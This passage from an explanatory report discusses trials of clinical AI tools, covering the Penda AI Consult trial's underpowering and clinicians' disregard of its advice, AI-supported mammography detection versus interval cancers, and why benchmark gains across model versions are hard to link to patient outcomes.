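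This may be partly because clinicians often disregarded good advice. An expert panel reviewed 1,000 outputs that came with red alerts and judged 91.8% of them definitely or mostly safe and appropriate. The clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The panel considered their choice unjustified in 71.6% of cases. Unlike the earlier study, the trial added no incentives to use the tool.

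The trial was also too small to detect a modest benefit. Agweyu and colleagues had planned it to detect a halving of treatment failure, from 2% to 1%. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 2.0% to 1.5%, a trial with the same allowance for differences between clinicians would need about 32,000 patients. Simulations put the number needed for hospitalization and death at more than 100,000. The team decided against extending the trial because of the cost and organization required.

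Agweyu and colleagues suggest that Penda's already high standards left little room for improvement, and that 14 days may be too short to see later benefits. They also expect newer models to reason better, and they treat their results as evidence about one version at one point in time. *Nature Medicine* accepted the paper in June 2026, almost eleven months after the last patient enrolled.

### Detection and later cancers in breast screening

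AI-supported mammography screening, a better-developed field, shows the same difference between detection and later results. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers et al., 2026) reports a Swedish randomized trial of about 106,000 women. The AI system helps radiologists read breast X-rays and is not an agent. Radiologists using it detected 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% for the usual reading by two radiologists, and raised no more false alarms.

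The trial also counted interval cancers, which are diagnosed between two screenings. These can be cancers that screening missed, so a fall in their number is better evidence that patients benefit than a rise in detection is. Interval cancers were 12% less common with AI support, but the difference was not statistically significant.

For every 100 cancers in the control group, radiologists found about 74 at screening and 26 appeared later as interval cancers. The published figures imply that an equally large group with AI support had about 95 cancers found at screening and 23 interval cancers. AI support added about 21 detected cancers but prevented only about three interval cancers. Some of the extra cancers might otherwise have been found at the next screening, and others might never have caused symptoms. Finding a cancer earlier can still help a patient, but longer follow-up is needed to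 show whether fewer women die.

### Successive versions of one agent

None of these studies followed one agent through successive versions to see whether patients did better as its benchmark score rose. Most compared an AI system with other systems or with care without AI. These comparisons can show that a tool is useful, but not how much more useful it would be if it scored five points higher on HealthBench Professional.

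Penda comes closest to testing whether higher model scores improve outcomes, because it has used several generations of decision support. The first, in 2019 and 2020, used fixed rules. Within a year, and with other efforts to improve quality, the share of care that followed guidelines rose from 40% to over 90%. The first version of AI Consult, in February 2024, gave advice only when clinicians asked for it, which they did in about 60% of visits. The second version, from January 2025, checks every visit automatically. The main change between the two versions was how the advice reached clinicians. Both Penda studies also compared the second version with no AI support, so neither can link a higher model score to better outcomes.

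AMIE's model changed halfway through the Boston study, but comparing the results before and after the change gives only weak evidence about which model diagnosed more accurately. With about 50 patients per model and a success rate near 90%, the difference in accuracy would have a standard error of about 6 percentage points. The two groups of patients also came at different times and were not randomly assigned to a model.

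A proper trial would randomly assign clinicians to the old or the new version. Suppose AI Consult actually reduces treatment failure from 2.0% to 1.5%, and a better version would reduce it to 1.4%. Detecting that further improvement would take about 340,000 patients per version, with the same chance of success and the same allowance for differences between clinicians as before. Measuring clinicians' errors would be far more practical, because physicians would need to rate about 15,000 visits per version to detect a fall in treatment errors from 49% to 47%.
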